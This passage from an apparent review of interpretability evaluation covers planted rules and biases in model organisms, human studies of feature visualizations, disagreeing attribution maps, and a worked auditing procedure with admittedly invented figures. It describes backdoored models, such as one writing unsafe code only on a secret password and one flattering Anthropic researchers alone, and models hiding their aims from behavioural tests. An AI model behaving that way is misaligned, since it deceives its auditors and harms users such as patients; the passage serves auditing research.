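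The way a rule is planted in a model can also make interpretability tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with the same rules but a gentler method, because the original training had damaged some models' ability to hold a conversation or explain an answer. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so its failure in *Pando* may be partly due to this damage.

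Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in a model that answered medical questions, towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively and giving Asian patients low doses. All three internal tools helped an auditing agent find the race bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Without internal tools, the agent did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). A benchmark would therefore favour behavioural methods if its models often mentioned their biases, and internal methods if they did not.

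Planting a feature in a model is still the only way to know what an investigator missed, and the results are most convincing when they hold across several ways of planting it. Wang and colleagues also recommend moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original model. In one model, keeping 80% of the weight change left the bias as strong as before and restored much of the medical accuracy lost in training.

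### Testing the explanations on people

An interpretability method can be accurate and still mislead its user. Some researchers have tested this with psychophysics, treating the person as the subject and the explanation as the stimulus. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) studied computer-generated images designed to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. These images often look like eyes, fur or wheels, and many researchers believed that they isolate what the unit responds to.

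Participants saw nine generated images for a unit, then two copies of a photograph, each with a plain square covering a different place. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who understood what the unit responded to would choose the copy that left that feature visible. People scored 60% with no example images, 67% with the generated ones, and 66–67% with other examples, including ordinary photographs that activated the unit strongly. If people either know the answer or guess, an accuracy of A means that they know it in a fraction 2A − 1 of trials. The generated images therefore raised that fraction from 20% to 34%, and ordinary photographs did about as well.

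Single units may have been the wrong thing to explain, because many of them respond to several unrelated patterns. Colin and colleagues compared units with sparse patterns across a whole layer, using 560 participants and a method related to sparse autoencoders. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or pattern, and chose which of two new images belonged with them. The sparse patterns were easier to recognise, especially in the network's deepest layers. Setting them to zero also changed the network's output more than setting single units to zero did. This second result is important because a pattern that makes sense to people can have no effect on the network's output. But recognising a pattern is easier than predicting what the network will do with it, so the two experiments' results are not directly comparable.

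A more basic problem with attribution maps is that they disagree with one another. *MAPS* (Muzellec, Kashef Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 attribution methods to 11 image networks. Using a different method on the same network changed the map far more than using the same method on a separately trained copy. The network's strategy is the same whichever method is used, so at least some of these maps must be poor guides to what it relies on.

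Muzellec and colleagues compared the methods by showing people and macaques only the pixels that each map scored highest, then checking whether they found the same images easy or hard as when they saw the full pictures. Accuracy alone would have been a bad test, because people recognised 93% of objects with the background removed, yet their pattern of errors matched the pattern for full pictures less well (0.38) than it did with regions chosen by Bubbles (0.56). The best combinations of network and map matched behaviour as well as Bubbles did and needed far fewer trials. This makes them useful for studying human and macaque vision, but it does not prove that they describe the network correctly, because a map could highlight what people use in a picture and miss the network's own shortcut. Testing the maps on networks with planted shortcuts would settle whether they describe the network correctly.

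### What behaviour cannot separate

No behavioural experiment can distinguish two mechanisms that give the same response to every input it tests. Suppose a language model writes unsafe code only when a prompt contains a particular eight-letter password. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible passwords, so an experimenter who tried a million at random would have about a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding it. Barez and colleagues argue on similar grounds that behavioural safety measures are unreliable when a model deliberately hides its aims.

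Most internal tools have a version of the same problem, because activations are also responses to particular inputs. An internal feature that detects the password may stay inactive until the password appears. The weights contain the whole mechanism, but nobody can yet work it out from them for a large model. In *AuditBench*, one planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent find it. Having the model write the user's messages helped the agent find it in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models, because the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

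Researchers who favour behavioural tests object that an internal finding means little until someone shows that it affects what the model does. In the logit lens results in *Pando*, for example, a model registered all ten attributes but used only a few. An intervention partly answers this objection because it measures a change in the output. But it may push the model into a state that no real input would produce, so the researcher still needs to check that the cue matters in ordinary inputs.

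Supporters of internal methods often reply that these methods are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses that other tests can check. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an internal tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and report that a language model could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This result weakens the supporters' argument, though the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes and may have included the most telling details. The bottled-water case is better evidence that an internal tool can lead an investigator to something new.

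When researchers can edit the cue, they should use the result of the edit to judge whether the model relies on it. Interpretability methods are worth the extra work when nobody knows what to edit, or when no clean edit exists, such as when checking whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested changed its answer.

### A combined procedure

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a medical language model uses any unwanted shortcuts when it recommends doses. The researchers have the model's weights but don't suspect any particular shortcut. The figures below are invented.

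1. **Propose a feature.** The researchers run the model on 1,000 patient descriptions and use a sparse autoencoder to list the internal features that are most active just before it recommends a low dose. One of them is also active on the word "Asian".
2. **Edit the input.** They write 500 new descriptions in two versions, which differ only in whether the patient is Asian or white. They leave out drugs for which doctors do recommend different doses. The model chooses the low dose for 72% of the Asian patients and 30% of the white ones, so the edit has an effect of 42 percentage points.
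3. **Check the route.** They run the Asian versions again, but replace the internal feature's value with its value from the matching white version. The low dose falls from 72% to 40%.

The share of the effect that disappears is

(72 − 40) / (72 − 30) = 76%.

As a control, the researchers replace the values of other, equally active features in the same way. If the rate then changes by only a point or two, general disruption probably didn't cause the fall. They can also copy the feature's value from the Asian versions into the white ones, which should raise the rate above 30%.

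The remaining 24% may come from other internal routes or from errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. The results of the second and third steps can also conflict, and each combination calls for a different response.

| Does the edit change the dose? | Does replacing the feature change it? | Most likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model relies on the patient's race, partly through this feature | Correct the model, then repeat both tests |
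| Yes | No | The model relies on race by another route | Correct the model, and look for the other route |
| No | Yes | Something else in the descriptions drives the feature | Edit other details that activate it |
| No | No | The feature is active but has little effect on the dose | Try the next feature on the list |

The second step needs new descriptions because a sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of internal features, and some will correlate with low doses by chance in any set of 1,000 descriptions. The edits are the cheapest part of the procedure. Karvonen and colleagues' investigator ran between 5 and 15 of them for each behaviour, at a total cost of one or two dollars.
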